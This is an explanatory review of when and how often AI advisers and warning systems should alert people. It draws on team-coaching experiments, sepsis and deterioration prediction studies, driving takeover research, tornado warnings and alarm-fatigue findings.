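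When a trigger occurred, the adviser estimated how much the message would improve qualities such as coordination and motivation, and chose accordingly. These estimates came partly from what Pynadath and colleagues call "significant guesswork". The adviser could send each kind of message only once per mission.

The 13 teams with this adviser had the lowest mission scores in the study. They had also scored lower on tests of gaming skill beforehand, and their adviser sent the fewest messages, so the mission scores are weak evidence about its timing. Teams with a human adviser didn't do significantly better than teams with no adviser, so advice may not have been able to help much in this game.

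Pynadath and colleagues also looked for signs that players acted on the messages. After the adviser pointed out that a player was ignoring requests, requests were ignored less often in 12 of 18 missions. After it suggested that someone help a player with at least five unanswered requests, the number of these requests fell in only 2 of 20. Even the better result is hard to interpret, because if an adviser speaks when a problem is at its worst, the problem will often shrink afterwards whether or not anyone reads the message.

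Across the six AI advisers, Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments*, counted 2,067 messages in 232 missions, or about nine per mission. Some advisers sent a lot of encouragement and others sent none. Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions*, found that the total number of messages was barely related to how well a team did. The kind of message was more closely related to the score in the second mission:

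| Kind of message | Share of all messages | Correlation with mission score |
|---|---|---|
| Useful information, such as a victim nearby | 3% | +0.32 |
| Progress updates, such as the time left | 7% | +0.25 |
| Encouragement and praise | 30% | −0.24 |
| Statements about what a player seemed to think or need | 14% | −0.29 |

The first three correlations use each kind's share of the messages a team received, and the last uses the number of such messages. All four are fairly weak. Repetition may have been part of the problem with encouragement. In one mission, an adviser sent "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes.

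These figures can't show that the messages caused the scores, because the advisers were reacting to what the teams did. Players could put markers on a shared map to show where they had found victims. Among the teams one adviser worked with, those that received a larger share of reminders about markers placed fewer of them. The reminders may have annoyed people, but an adviser will also send more reminders to a team that keeps forgetting to place markers.

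In *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (ASU News, 2024), a look back at the program, researcher Adam Fouse called the AI's ability to give the right information at the right time "a bit limited". That seems fair for the advisers of the time, though today's models can understand far more of what a team says and does.

### Should messages wait until someone asks?

A team can avoid unwanted messages by having the AI speak only on request. *Communication Styles in Human-AI Teams Tasked with Urban Search and Rescue Missions* (Amresh, Cooke and Fouse, 2023) reports a test of this in a similar DARPA-funded game. Four teams of three people played repeatedly over several weeks. For half of that time, the AI messaged players whenever a rule applied, such as when a medic had saved nobody for 30 seconds. For the other half, it messaged them only when they asked for guidance.

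The AI gave an average of 26.4 messages per mission when it sent them unprompted and 6.8 when players had to ask. The number of victims saved and the share of messages that players followed did not differ significantly. Players followed more unprompted messages in total, but only because they received more of them.

This differs from some results for individuals. Kokje et al. and Giacchetta et al. found that people followed an AI's answer more often when they had asked for it. In those experiments, people could ask about the case that puzzled them. The players in the rescue game could only ask for whatever guidance was available, which might have been unrelated to their problem.

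Four teams are too few to settle the question. Champoux, Klinefelter and colleagues also warn of a ceiling effect in their slides about the study's design, *Human-system collaboration and communication methods in a synthetic test environment* (2022). Teams may become so good at the game that advice can't improve their scores. Amresh and colleagues noticed boredom as well. About halfway through, several teams refused to change a strategy they considered good enough.

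In an earlier phase with 18 other teams, a researcher posing as an AI gave either commands, such as "go to the library", or information, such as the fact that part of the map still needed exploring. Players acted on information more often than on commands. Many were experienced gamers who may have preferred to draw their own conclusions, and people without that experience might find commands easier to use when in a hurry. Even so, the result is another reason for designers to treat facts and answers differently.

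### A coach that spots conflicting plans

A more promising approach is for the AI to speak only when teammates are heading for a mistake they can't see themselves. *Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents an AI coach that does this. *Automated Task-Time Interventions to Improve Teamwork using Imitation Learning* (Seo, Han and Unhelkar, 2023) had tested the coach's underlying method only on simulated teams.

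The researchers used two computer games. In Movers, two teammates carry three heavy boxes to a truck. Each box needs both of them, so they lose time if they walk to different boxes. In Flood, a police car and a fire truck have 30 steps to rescue seven people from three places. One vehicle is enough at two of the places, but reaching the four people at the third takes both. The teammates can't talk, and each sees only part of the map.

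To train the coach, 40 people played the games and reported where they were heading. From these records, the software learned how people with different intentions tend to move. During a new game, it works backwards from each player's moves to the intention that probably explains them. It then makes two predictions: the score if the players carry on with their present intentions, and the score if they switch to the best shared plan. It interrupts if:

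score with the best shared plan − score with present intentions > cost of interrupting + safety margin

In Movers, the cost of an interruption was 1 point and the safety margin was 5. If the coach expects a score of 80 from the players' present intentions and 88 from the best plan, it speaks, because the gain of 8 is more than the cost and margin combined. If the best plan would bring only 84, it stays silent, even though the players are making a mistake. The margin prevents interruptions over small gains, some of which will be errors in the coach's estimates. This is a team version of a general rule for deciding when an interruption is worthwhile.

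Sixty new participants then played the games, half with the coach and half without. Each had a software-controlled robot as a teammate.

| | Movers | Flood |
|---|---|---|
| Average score without the coach | 78.6 | 5.3 |
| Average score with the coach | 90.8 | 6.1 |
| Average number of interruptions | 3.9 | 2.3 |

Both improvements were statistically significant. The Movers score starts at 150 and falls by one point for each step, and the researchers also deducted a point for each interruption. The Flood score is the number of people rescued. The researchers deducted nothing for interruptions in Flood because they considered a short delay worthwhile if it helps save a life.

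The coach had large advantages over the ASIST advisers. Its model of the task was good enough to calculate the best plan, and it had a view of the whole map, which the players lacked. It was also their only source of information about each other's plans. Teammates who can talk could sometimes get the same information by asking a quick question. The game also paused for each message, while a fire or an operation would continue.

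The experiment shows that these messages helped, but it doesn't show that the rule chose the best moments to send them. To test that, the researchers would have needed another group that got the same kind of help at fixed or random times. Each team also had only one human, so the experiment couldn't show how two people would react if the coach told one of them to give up a plan.

Participants generally rated the coach as helpful but were less satisfied with its timing in Flood. "The AI Coach's suggestions were timely" was the only statement about the coach that did not get more positive than negative responses. One participant complained that they wasted a few moves because a suggestion came late. The coach has to watch people move before it can tell where they are going, and by then they may already have gone the wrong way. Excessive caution was probably not the main cause of the delay,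 because the safety margin in Flood was only 0.1 of a rescue.

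## How early should a warning come?

A warning should come early enough for someone to act on it, but earlier warnings rest on less evidence and are wrong more often. The time between a warning and the event it warns of is called its lead time. In a hospital, a long lead time can make a warning seem more useful than it is, because the warning adds little if the doctor has already spotted the problem.

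### What a more certain warning costs

Suppose a hospital monitor takes a reading every 15 minutes. The readings vary randomly around a steady level while the patient is stable, and around a higher level once the patient starts to decline. An alert after a single high reading will often be wrong, but waiting for more readings delays the warning when the patient really is declining.

Statisticians call this the quickest-detection problem. In 1954, the British statistician E. S. Page proposed a method that works as follows:

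1. After each reading, the software works out how much likelier that reading would be if the patient were declining than if the patient were stable, and takes the logarithm of the ratio.
2. It adds the result to a running score, which it never lets fall below zero.
3. It sounds an alert when the score reaches a set threshold.

While the patient is stable, the score keeps dropping back towards zero. Once the decline begins, the score climbs by the amount of information that each reading carries on average, so the delay is roughly the threshold divided by that amount. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer very quickly, because the time between them grows exponentially. When false alarms are rare, this gives:

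average delay ≈ ln(mean time between false alarms) / information per observation

Both times are counted in observations. The mathematician Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that no method can do much better than this when false alarms are rare. The information is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds that the patient is declining by about 2.7. If a decline raises the readings by one standard deviation of their random variation, each reading provides 0.5 nats on average.

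| Mean time between false alarms | Delay at 0.5 nats per observation | Delay at 1 nat per observation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 observations | 9.2 observations | 4.6 observations |
| 1,000 observations | 13.8 observations | 6.9 observations |

With a reading every 15 minutes, 100 observations take about a day and 1,000 take about ten days. Cutting false alarms to a tenth delays the warning by about 4.6 readings at 0.5 nats per reading, or roughly 70 minutes. That delay may be acceptable if patients decline over days. But if a crisis comes four hours after the decline begins, the lead time falls from about 1 hour 40 minutes to about half an hour.

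Better data avoids the dilemma, at least in part. Readings that carry twice as much information halve the delay without adding any false alarms.

The formula assumes that the change is sudden and that each reading is independent of the last. But patients often decline gradually, and a blood pressure reading usually resembles the one taken 15 minutes earlier, so real delays may well be longer.

### The same trade-off in hospital records

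*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores that hospitals use to spot deteriorating patients, using the records of 362,926 stays at seven US hospitals. A patient counted as deteriorating if they died on the ward or moved to intensive care within 24 hours of a score.

One of the six was the Epic Deterioration Index, an AI score from Epic, whose record-keeping software many US hospitals use. At a low threshold, its median lead time was 31 hours, but only 6.3% of its alerts were right (its positive predictive value). At a higher threshold, 14.5% were right, but the median lead time fell to one hour.

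A more accurate score makes the choice easier. At the higher threshold, an AI score called eCART was right 23.3% of the time, with a median lead time of 11 hours. Edelson and Churpek helped develop eCART, so independent comparisons would be useful. NEWS, a simple score that nurses can calculate by hand, had a median lead time of 8 hours at the higher threshold, so using AI did not guarantee an earlier warning.

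These lead times run from the first time a patient's score crossed the threshold, so a score that crossed it during a brief fever on Monday would count as a two-day warning if the patient went to intensive care with internal bleeding on Wednesday. Missed patients also count as zero hours in the medians, so a low median can mean that a score missed many patients rather than caught them late.

### Warnings that come after the doctor has acted

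Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Early treatment can save lives, so many hospitals use software to predict sepsis. Researchers often judge these predictions by whether they come before the patient meets the official definition of sepsis, but doctors may start treatment well before that.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested whether the first version of Epic's sepsis model predicted sepsis before clinicians suspected it. They studied 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, the first such order came before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

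They measured accuracy with the AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
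| Only those before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About 5% of all patients developed sepsis, so in the last row a flagged patient was no more likely to develop it than the average patient. Some of the model's apparent predictive ability probably came from the doctors, whose orders it used as data. A patient who has just started antibiotics is more likely than most to have sepsis.

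A lactate test is only weak evidence that a doctor has recognized sepsis, and it was the first such evidence in almost half of the cases, so the last row may understate the model's performance. But when Kamran and colleagues counted only orders for antibiotics and fluids, the AUROC was still only 0.55. An Epic spokesperson, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, responded that other organizations had reported benefits for patients when they used the same model in different workflows. Patients could benefit despite the low AUROC, since a late alert can still prompt someone to finish a treatment that a colleague has begun.

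The same version also did badly in two emergency departments in Houston. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found 2,253 visits in which the patient had sepsis and the software issued an alert. Half of those alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median lead time was zero minutes. Some of the delay came from how the alert was displayed. It appeared only when a clinician opened the patient's chart, which could be long after the patient had crossed the threshold.

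Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The model's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the definition of sepsis, and fell slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90, when the study counted only predictions made before clinicians acted. Among the patients it correctly flagged, its median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the four systems.

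That is a large improvement, but the lead may be less useful than it looks. The alerts were live, so some of the orders counted as clinicians recognizing sepsis may have been responses to the alert. In those cases, the "lead" measures how long clinicians took to react, and they might have acted just as soon without the alert. In one system, at least a quarter of the patients the model caught had no lead. The researchers also set the threshold to catch 60% of cases, which left 40% without a warning. Even so, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

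Even a warning that comes before a patient meets the official definition of sepsis may be too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians, who read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the definition. By that standard, a model that warns 4 hours before the patient meets the definition is 3 hours late. The real gap could be smaller, because clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a case description than they would on a busy ward.

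### Do the alerts save lives?

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University studied a different sepsis model, the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), in five hospitals over two years. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) contrasts their prospective evaluation with earlier work, most of which used old records.

Roy Adams and colleagues reported the main results in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. They analyzed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than when nobody did, after adjusting for how ill the patients were. In a companion paper, Katharine Henry and colleagues found that patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly also had their first antibiotics ordered almost two hours sooner.

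Every patient in the main analysis had an alert, so the analysis compares quick responses with slow ones and doesn't show how patients would have fared without the system. Clinicians may also respond fastest when a case is clear or the ward is quiet, and either could improve a patient's chances. The results are therefore consistent with early warnings saving lives but don't establish that they do.

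In a more recent study, RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, sent warnings from the Epic Deterioration Index directly to the phones of its rapid response teams, who treat patients in sudden decline. Thomas Nahass, Joseph Hanna and colleagues published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2026. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes and notifies the team when it passes 60. It sends no notification if the patient is already receiving intensive care or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours. These rules prevent many warnings about problems staff already know about.

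The researchers compared high-risk patients before and after the rollout, 23,132 in all, at 11 hospitals. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* gives the main results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients who died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| Stays in which a rapid response team was called | 25.3% | 37.5% |

Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. The odds of death were 18% lower after adjustment for differences in risk. The raw figures imply a fall of about 24%, so part of that fall came from differences between the two groups of patients.

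The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the alerts over the same period, so other changes in care could explain some of the benefit. The same program also introduced staff training and warnings in the electronic records, and the researchers think all of these contributed. The score also determined which patients counted as high-risk. If nurses checked patients more often after the rollout, more people with brief or mild problems might have crossed the cutoff of 60, which would have lowered the death rate among high-risk patients even if no additional patients survived.

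Still, the result suggests that warnings with short lead times can be useful. In Edelson and colleagues' data, the Epic score had a median lead time of only an hour at a threshold slightly below 60. An hour is of little use if the warning stays on a screen until the next round, but it may be enough if the team gets a message immediately.

Two other studies offer some support. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used the same Epic score in four units of one hospital, where the alerts prompted nurses and doctors to discuss the patient. It compared patients whose scores fell just above and just below the threshold, and found that the alerts reduced emergencies such as transfers to intensive care and calls to the rapid response team. At RWJBarnabas, where the alert goes to the rapid response team, calls to that team rose, as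 one would expect.

*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* compared one health system before and after Epic's sepsis predictions became visible to staff. While the predictions were visible, 1.21% of hospital stays ended in death, compared with an expected 1.82%, and fewer patients received antibiotics than expected. But this period lasted only four months, from August to December, and the expected figures came from a model of the earlier period. A seasonal change or a healthier group of patients could explain some of the difference.

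### A few seconds on the road

A car traveling at 100 km/h covers about 28 meters every second. A collision warning that comes a second earlier therefore gives the driver much more room to react, but it also comes when the car ahead may still speed up or turn off the road.

In a 2002 driving simulator experiment, John Lee, Daniel McGehee and colleagues compared early warnings, late warnings and no warnings for distracted drivers. The early warning reduced collisions by about 81% and the late one by 50%. The warnings helped because drivers took their foot off the accelerator sooner. They did not make drivers brake harder.

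Those tests favor early warnings because the warning sounded only when there was a simulated danger. On ordinary roads, most close approaches end without a crash, so an early warning will often sound when the driver has already seen the car ahead and is about to brake. Drivers may then find the warning annoying or switch it off.

A car that drives itself part of the time may need to hand control back to a person who is reading or looking at a phone. In the simulator study *"Take over!"* (2013), Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers either 5 or 7 seconds to take over before they reached an obstacle. Drivers with less time reacted faster, but generally less well. A quick response therefore doesn't show that a driver had enough time to understand the situation.

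Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of takeovers from automated driving and found average times of around three seconds. Drivers took longer when they were holding a phone or looking away from the road, and responded sooner when the situation was urgent or they could hear or feel the request. But individual times can vary widely. In a 2017 simulator experiment without any emergency, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control. Some of the slower drivers were probably just taking their time, but a system designed for the average driver would still leave many people with too little time.

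### Can a tornado warning come too early?

The useful lead time for a weather warning depends on what people can do in that time. A few minutes is enough to get into a basement, but moving patients out of a hospital takes much longer.

Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2008) found that tornado warnings in the United States reduced injuries. Deaths fell as lead times rose to about 15 minutes, but with longer lead times, deaths were higher than with no warning. Violent, long-lasting tornadoes are both easier to see coming and deadlier, and a few of them could produce this pattern, so the extra warning time itself is unlikely to have caused the additional deaths.

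People might also use a long warning badly. In 2009, Stephanie Hoekstra and colleagues surveyed 320 visitors to the National Weather Center in Oklahoma, when tornado warnings came 13 minutes ahead on average. The visitors wanted 34 minutes on average, well short of the hour or more that forecasters hoped to offer one day. Most said a tornado would feel less threatening with an hour's warning. Compared with a 15-minute warning, they put less priority on taking shelter and were somewhat more likely to say they would drive away.

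These were stated intentions from people interested enough in weather to visit a forecasting center, so the public may act differently. But the responses suggest that an early warning needs different instructions from a late one. An hour ahead, a forecaster could tell people to charge their phones, stay near shelter and expect an update.

### Decisions that don't wait for the AI

In an emergency, people may decide before the AI has enough information to advise them. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 35 clinicians who treat serious injuries. Each worked through 12 simulated cases, listening to a spoken report of about 90 seconds while a clock counted down. They had to decide whether the patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery, and had 30 seconds after the report ended to finish answering.

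In three cases, clinicians had no AI. In another three, a display summarized the findings as the report went on. In the remaining six, they saw the same summary, followed by the AI's recommendations at the end of the report. The researchers designed 75% of the recommendations to be correct.

In 134 of the 408 decisions that came with an AI recommendation, clinicians had answered and moved on before it appeared. In most of the others, they had already chosen an answer when it appeared. They switched in 15 of the 66 cases where their answer was wrong and the AI's was right, and in 2 of the 31 cases where their answer was right and the AI's was wrong.

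Clinicians were right about 65% of the time in the cases with recommendations and 56% of the time without AI, a significant difference. The summary alone made no significant difference. The recommendations themselves probably don't explain all of the improvement. When clinicians settled on a final answer before the report ended, they were right 64% of the time in the cases with recommendations and 55% of the time in those with only a summary, although the two displays were identical up to that point. Some of this gap could be due to chance, or to the early answers excluding clinicians who later corrected a mistake.

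Giving the recommendation sooner wouldn't necessarily fix the problem. About half of the first answers came after the ambulance report and vital signs but before the physical examination findings. An AI making a recommendation then would have had the same incomplete information. Mastrianni and colleagues note that early advice could stop a team from preparing an unnecessary transfusion, but would also be less accurate.

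*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) compared a fast, less accurate AI with a slower, more accurate one. Seventeen people watched a dim landscape from a simulated drone and had about 2.5 seconds to decide whether each object was a target. A marker over the object turned red or blue to show the AI's answer. The fast AI answered at once, and the slow one took roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds.

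| | Fast AI | Slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy | 78% | 90% |
| People's accuracy when the AI was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| People's accuracy when the AI was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| People's overall accuracy, calculated from the rows above | 79% | 87% |

People did better with the slow AI, and its mistakes misled them less. Baker and colleagues think the delay gave people time to form their own view, which would reduce anchoring. Some may also have answered before the marker changed color, in which case the AI could not have influenced them. But the two AIs differed in accuracy as well as speed, so the experiment can't show how much the delay mattered. People may have treated the AIs differently because one was wrong more often.

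The researchers also combined the answers of these 17 people into simulated teams. When the AI was wrong, teams of eight were right 74% of the time with the fast AI and 100% of the time with the slow one. The simulations produced more than 11 million team decisions, but they all reuse the same few answers. The perfect score with the slow AI rests on about 15 AI mistakes (10% of 150 objects). The paper also describes the experiment's six blocks inconsistently. In one passage, workload is the same in every block and each AI has three blocks, while in another the blocks alternate between low and high workload. The results are best treated as a reason to run a larger experiment that varies speed and accuracy separately.

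### Warning in stages

A designer doesn't have to choose a single moment. The software can send a mild warning early and a stronger one when it has more evidence. This makes sense if people can do something cheap at the first stage, because an action is worth taking when:

probability of the event × benefit of acting > cost of acting

Suppose acting in time is worth 100 points to a patient. An extra check by a nurse takes staff time valued at 5 points, and a visit from a specialist team takes 25 points' worth. If either would bring the full benefit, the check is worthwhile once the risk passes 5%, and the visit once it passes 25%. With a single alert at 25%, staff would miss the chance for an early check, but specialists would be called out far too often if the alert came at 5%.

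The quickest-detection formula gives a rough estimate of the time between the stages. With a reading every 15 minutes and 0.5 nats per reading, a first warning that allows one false alarm every 100 readings would come about 70 minutes before a second that allows one every 1,000. In exchange for that extra time, staff would get ten times as many false alarms from the first warning as from the second.

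Some hospital systems already work in stages. *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* describes software that issued a first warning at a median of 6 hours before sepsis and a full alert at a median of 4 hours. Even the first warning may come a little late if, as the surveyed clinicians suggested, doctors would ideally start antibiotics 7 hours before the official onset. RWJBarnabas sorts patients into green, yellow and red groups, and messages the rapid response team only about those in red. The hospitals introduced the color groups together with the phone alerts and training, so their results don't show what the groups alone added.

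Staged warnings can also fail if the first warning is usually wrong, because people may learn to wait for the second. The system then gives no more lead time than a single late alert, and it also sends messages that nobody acts on. A first warning is more likely to be useful if it recommends a specific action, such as repeating a blood test within the hour. The result gives the software new evidence, which can make the second warning earlier and more certain.

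RWJBarnabas is now trying to identify patients whose scores are rising quickly, before they reach the red group. A score that goes from 20 to 50 in two hours may be more worrying than one that has stayed at 55 all week, but the second patient would count as sicker under a single threshold. Using the trend might give staff more time without lowering the threshold for every patient.

Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that software could also help people decide whether to wait. For a patient with a head injury, it could estimate how likely a brain scan is to change the recommendation, how long the scan will take, and how the patient's condition might change in the meantime. A surgeon could then weigh a ten-minute wait against the risk of operating too soon.

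## How many alerts can people take seriously?

There is no fixed number, because people's response depends on how often alerts are right as well as how many arrive. When an event is rare, even fairly accurate software produces mostly false alarms, and people learn to ignore some of its warnings. Sending fewer alerts can help if the remaining ones still cover the dangerous cases, but it doesn't guarantee that people will check those more carefully.

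### Why most alerts about rare events are wrong

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 20 of whom are deteriorating, and software that checks each patient once. Its sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of stable patients it doesn't flag, is 90%. It therefore flags 16 of the 20 deteriorating patients and 98 of the 980 stable ones. Of these 114 alerts, 16 are right, so the positive predictive value is 14%. In general, if *p* is the share of patients who are deteriorating (the base rate):

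positive predictive value = sensitivity × *p* / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

The table shows what happens if the hospital lowers or raises its alert threshold, and how the positive predictive value changes with the base rate.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts at 2% base rate | Patients missed at 2% base rate | Alerts that are right: 0.5% base rate | 2% base rate | 10% base rate |
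|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 75% | 264 | 1 | 2% | 7% | 30% |
| Middle | 80% | 90% | 114 | 4 | 4% | 14% | 47% |
| High | 60% | 97% | 41 | 8 | 9% | 29% | 69% |

The same software can be useful in an intensive care unit, where many patients deteriorate, and a nuisance on an ordinary ward, where few do. For half of the alerts to be right at a 2% base rate, without missing more patients, the hospital would have to cut false alerts from 98 to 16, which requires a specificity of 98.4%. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, pointed out that even very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds often have a low positive predictive value. In a current example, alerts from the updated Epic sepsis model were right 13% to 26% of the time.

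Checking more often also produces more false alerts. If software checks every 15 minutes and each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alert, 62% of stable patients will set off at least one in a day. The real figure would be lower, because successive readings aren't independent.

An alert that is right 14% of the time can still be worth having. A nurse who visits the 114 flagged patients finds 16 of the 20 who are deteriorating, without visiting the other 886. But 98 of the visits will be to stable patients, and the nurse may start to skip some flagged patients.

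### Answering only some of the alarms

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding computer task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms if a quarter were true. The other 10% answered either almost all of the alarms or almost none.

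Matching is a poor strategy if people can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25 out of 100 alarms are true, someone who answers a random quarter of them will respond to about 6 true alarms and 19 false ones. Each alarm has the same chance of being true, so the person should answer all of them if answering one is worthwhile, and none otherwise. The students who went to an extreme may therefore have had the better strategy, provided they picked the right extreme.

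Outside the laboratory, people can often do better than choose at random which alarms to answer. A nurse may know that one patient's sensor keeps slipping off, or may glance through the door before deciding whether to go in. Skipping alarms is sensible to the extent that such clues are reliable.

### What silence is worth

A monitoring system also affects people when it's silent. If it gives many false alarms, people have reason to answer alarms more slowly or not at all. If it misses many real problems, people keep checking for themselves during silence and have less attention for other work. Alarm researchers call answering an alarm "compliance" and staying at ease during silence "reliance", a narrower use of "reliance" than in research on AI advice.

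In theory, false alarms shouldn't make people worry when there is no alert. In the hospital example, only 14% of alerts are right, but 99.5% of the patients without an alert are stable. An ideal nurse would therefore doubt the alerts without worrying about the other patients.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people do this. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for system failures. Some students had no help, and others had a voice alarm that was perfect, gave false alarms or missed failures. Each student had 80 test trials, half of them with a failure. One imperfect alarm gave false alarms on 32 trials but never missed a failure, and the other missed failures on 32 trials but never gave a false alarm.

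The students whose alarm missed failures caught 95% of those failures themselves. The students with false alarms responded to 93% of the true alarms, close to the 96% for students with a perfect alarm. But they also reported a failure after 35% of the false alarms, and overall they were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no alarm. When the alarm was silent, they tracked the target less accurately than students with a perfect alarm, even though silence always meant that nothing was wrong. The false alarms had apparently made them watch the gauge more.

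This experiment had only about eight students per group, and each faulty alarm made one kind of mistake. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested systems that made both kinds. Sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3 after seeing a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat". The green cue's reliability did not affect how students responded to the red cue. But when the red cue was right only 75% of the time, students gave no sign of using the green cue, although it was right 90% of the time. They would have scored better by simply following the cues.

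False alarms are not always worse than misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) studied cockpit alerts and concluded that systems prone to misses hurt performance. A system that gave four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on another task. The harm from a false alarm may depend on how easily people can check it, since a pilot who can do so at a glance loses little time.

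*Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) compares false alarms with bad timing. In its first laboratory experiment, warnings sounded at the wrong moment in 20% of cases, but an early warning still helped people detect road hazards about 0.4 seconds sooner. In the second, where the mistakes included false alarms, the warnings didn't help at any level of reliability. Hazards were not equally common in the two experiments, so false alarms may not explain the whole difference.

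### Do people stop listening in real life?

False alarms may lead people to ignore true ones, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. Air traffic control seems a likely place to find it. Conflict alerts warn controllers that two aircraft are on course to come too close, and *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of these alerts in US en-route centers were a nuisance.

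Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for the effect in radar records of 497 alerts from five facilities. Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore a true alert, respond to it late, or let aircraft get too close together.

The records also suggest why. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded because they had seen the conflict coming on their own screens, so they could treat an alert as a second opinion. A nurse down the corridor may have no other sign that a patient is in trouble. We also can't learn from the study what happens when nearly every alert is false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that in one West African airspace, experts judged 313 of 315 conflict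 alerts over 11 months to be false.

Studies disagree about whether false alarms make people less likely to act on tornado warnings. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009) studied tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found more deaths and injuries in areas with a higher share of false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. But when JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, the actual share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether they said they would take shelter. Most people thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, which may be why false alarms hadn't made them less willing to take shelter. Survey answers are weaker evidence than deaths, but areas with many false alarms may also differ in other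 ways that make tornadoes deadlier.

In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), people decided each night whether to treat a town's roads against ice. When the advice they received had produced many false alarms, they followed it less and made worse decisions. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made little difference, but telling people the probability of freezing improved their decisions. A warm night also doesn't prove that a warning of a 30% chance of ice was wrong.

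### Too many alerts, or the same one too often?

Alert fatigue could come from overload, where people get so many alerts that they can't pick out the important ones. It could also come from habituation, where people stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. Overload calls for fewer, more informative alerts. If the cause is habituation, changing how the alert looks might be enough.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations using three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians at health centers in and around New York City. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and accepted 19% of them. They also received about 1,000 warnings a year about drug interactions and allergies, and accepted almost none.

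The results for reminders mostly fit overload:

- With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder.
- With each rise of 5 percentage points in the share of repeats (reminders the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year), they were 10% less likely to accept one.
- The number of patients and visits made no difference, so being busy did not in itself seem to cause alert fatigue.

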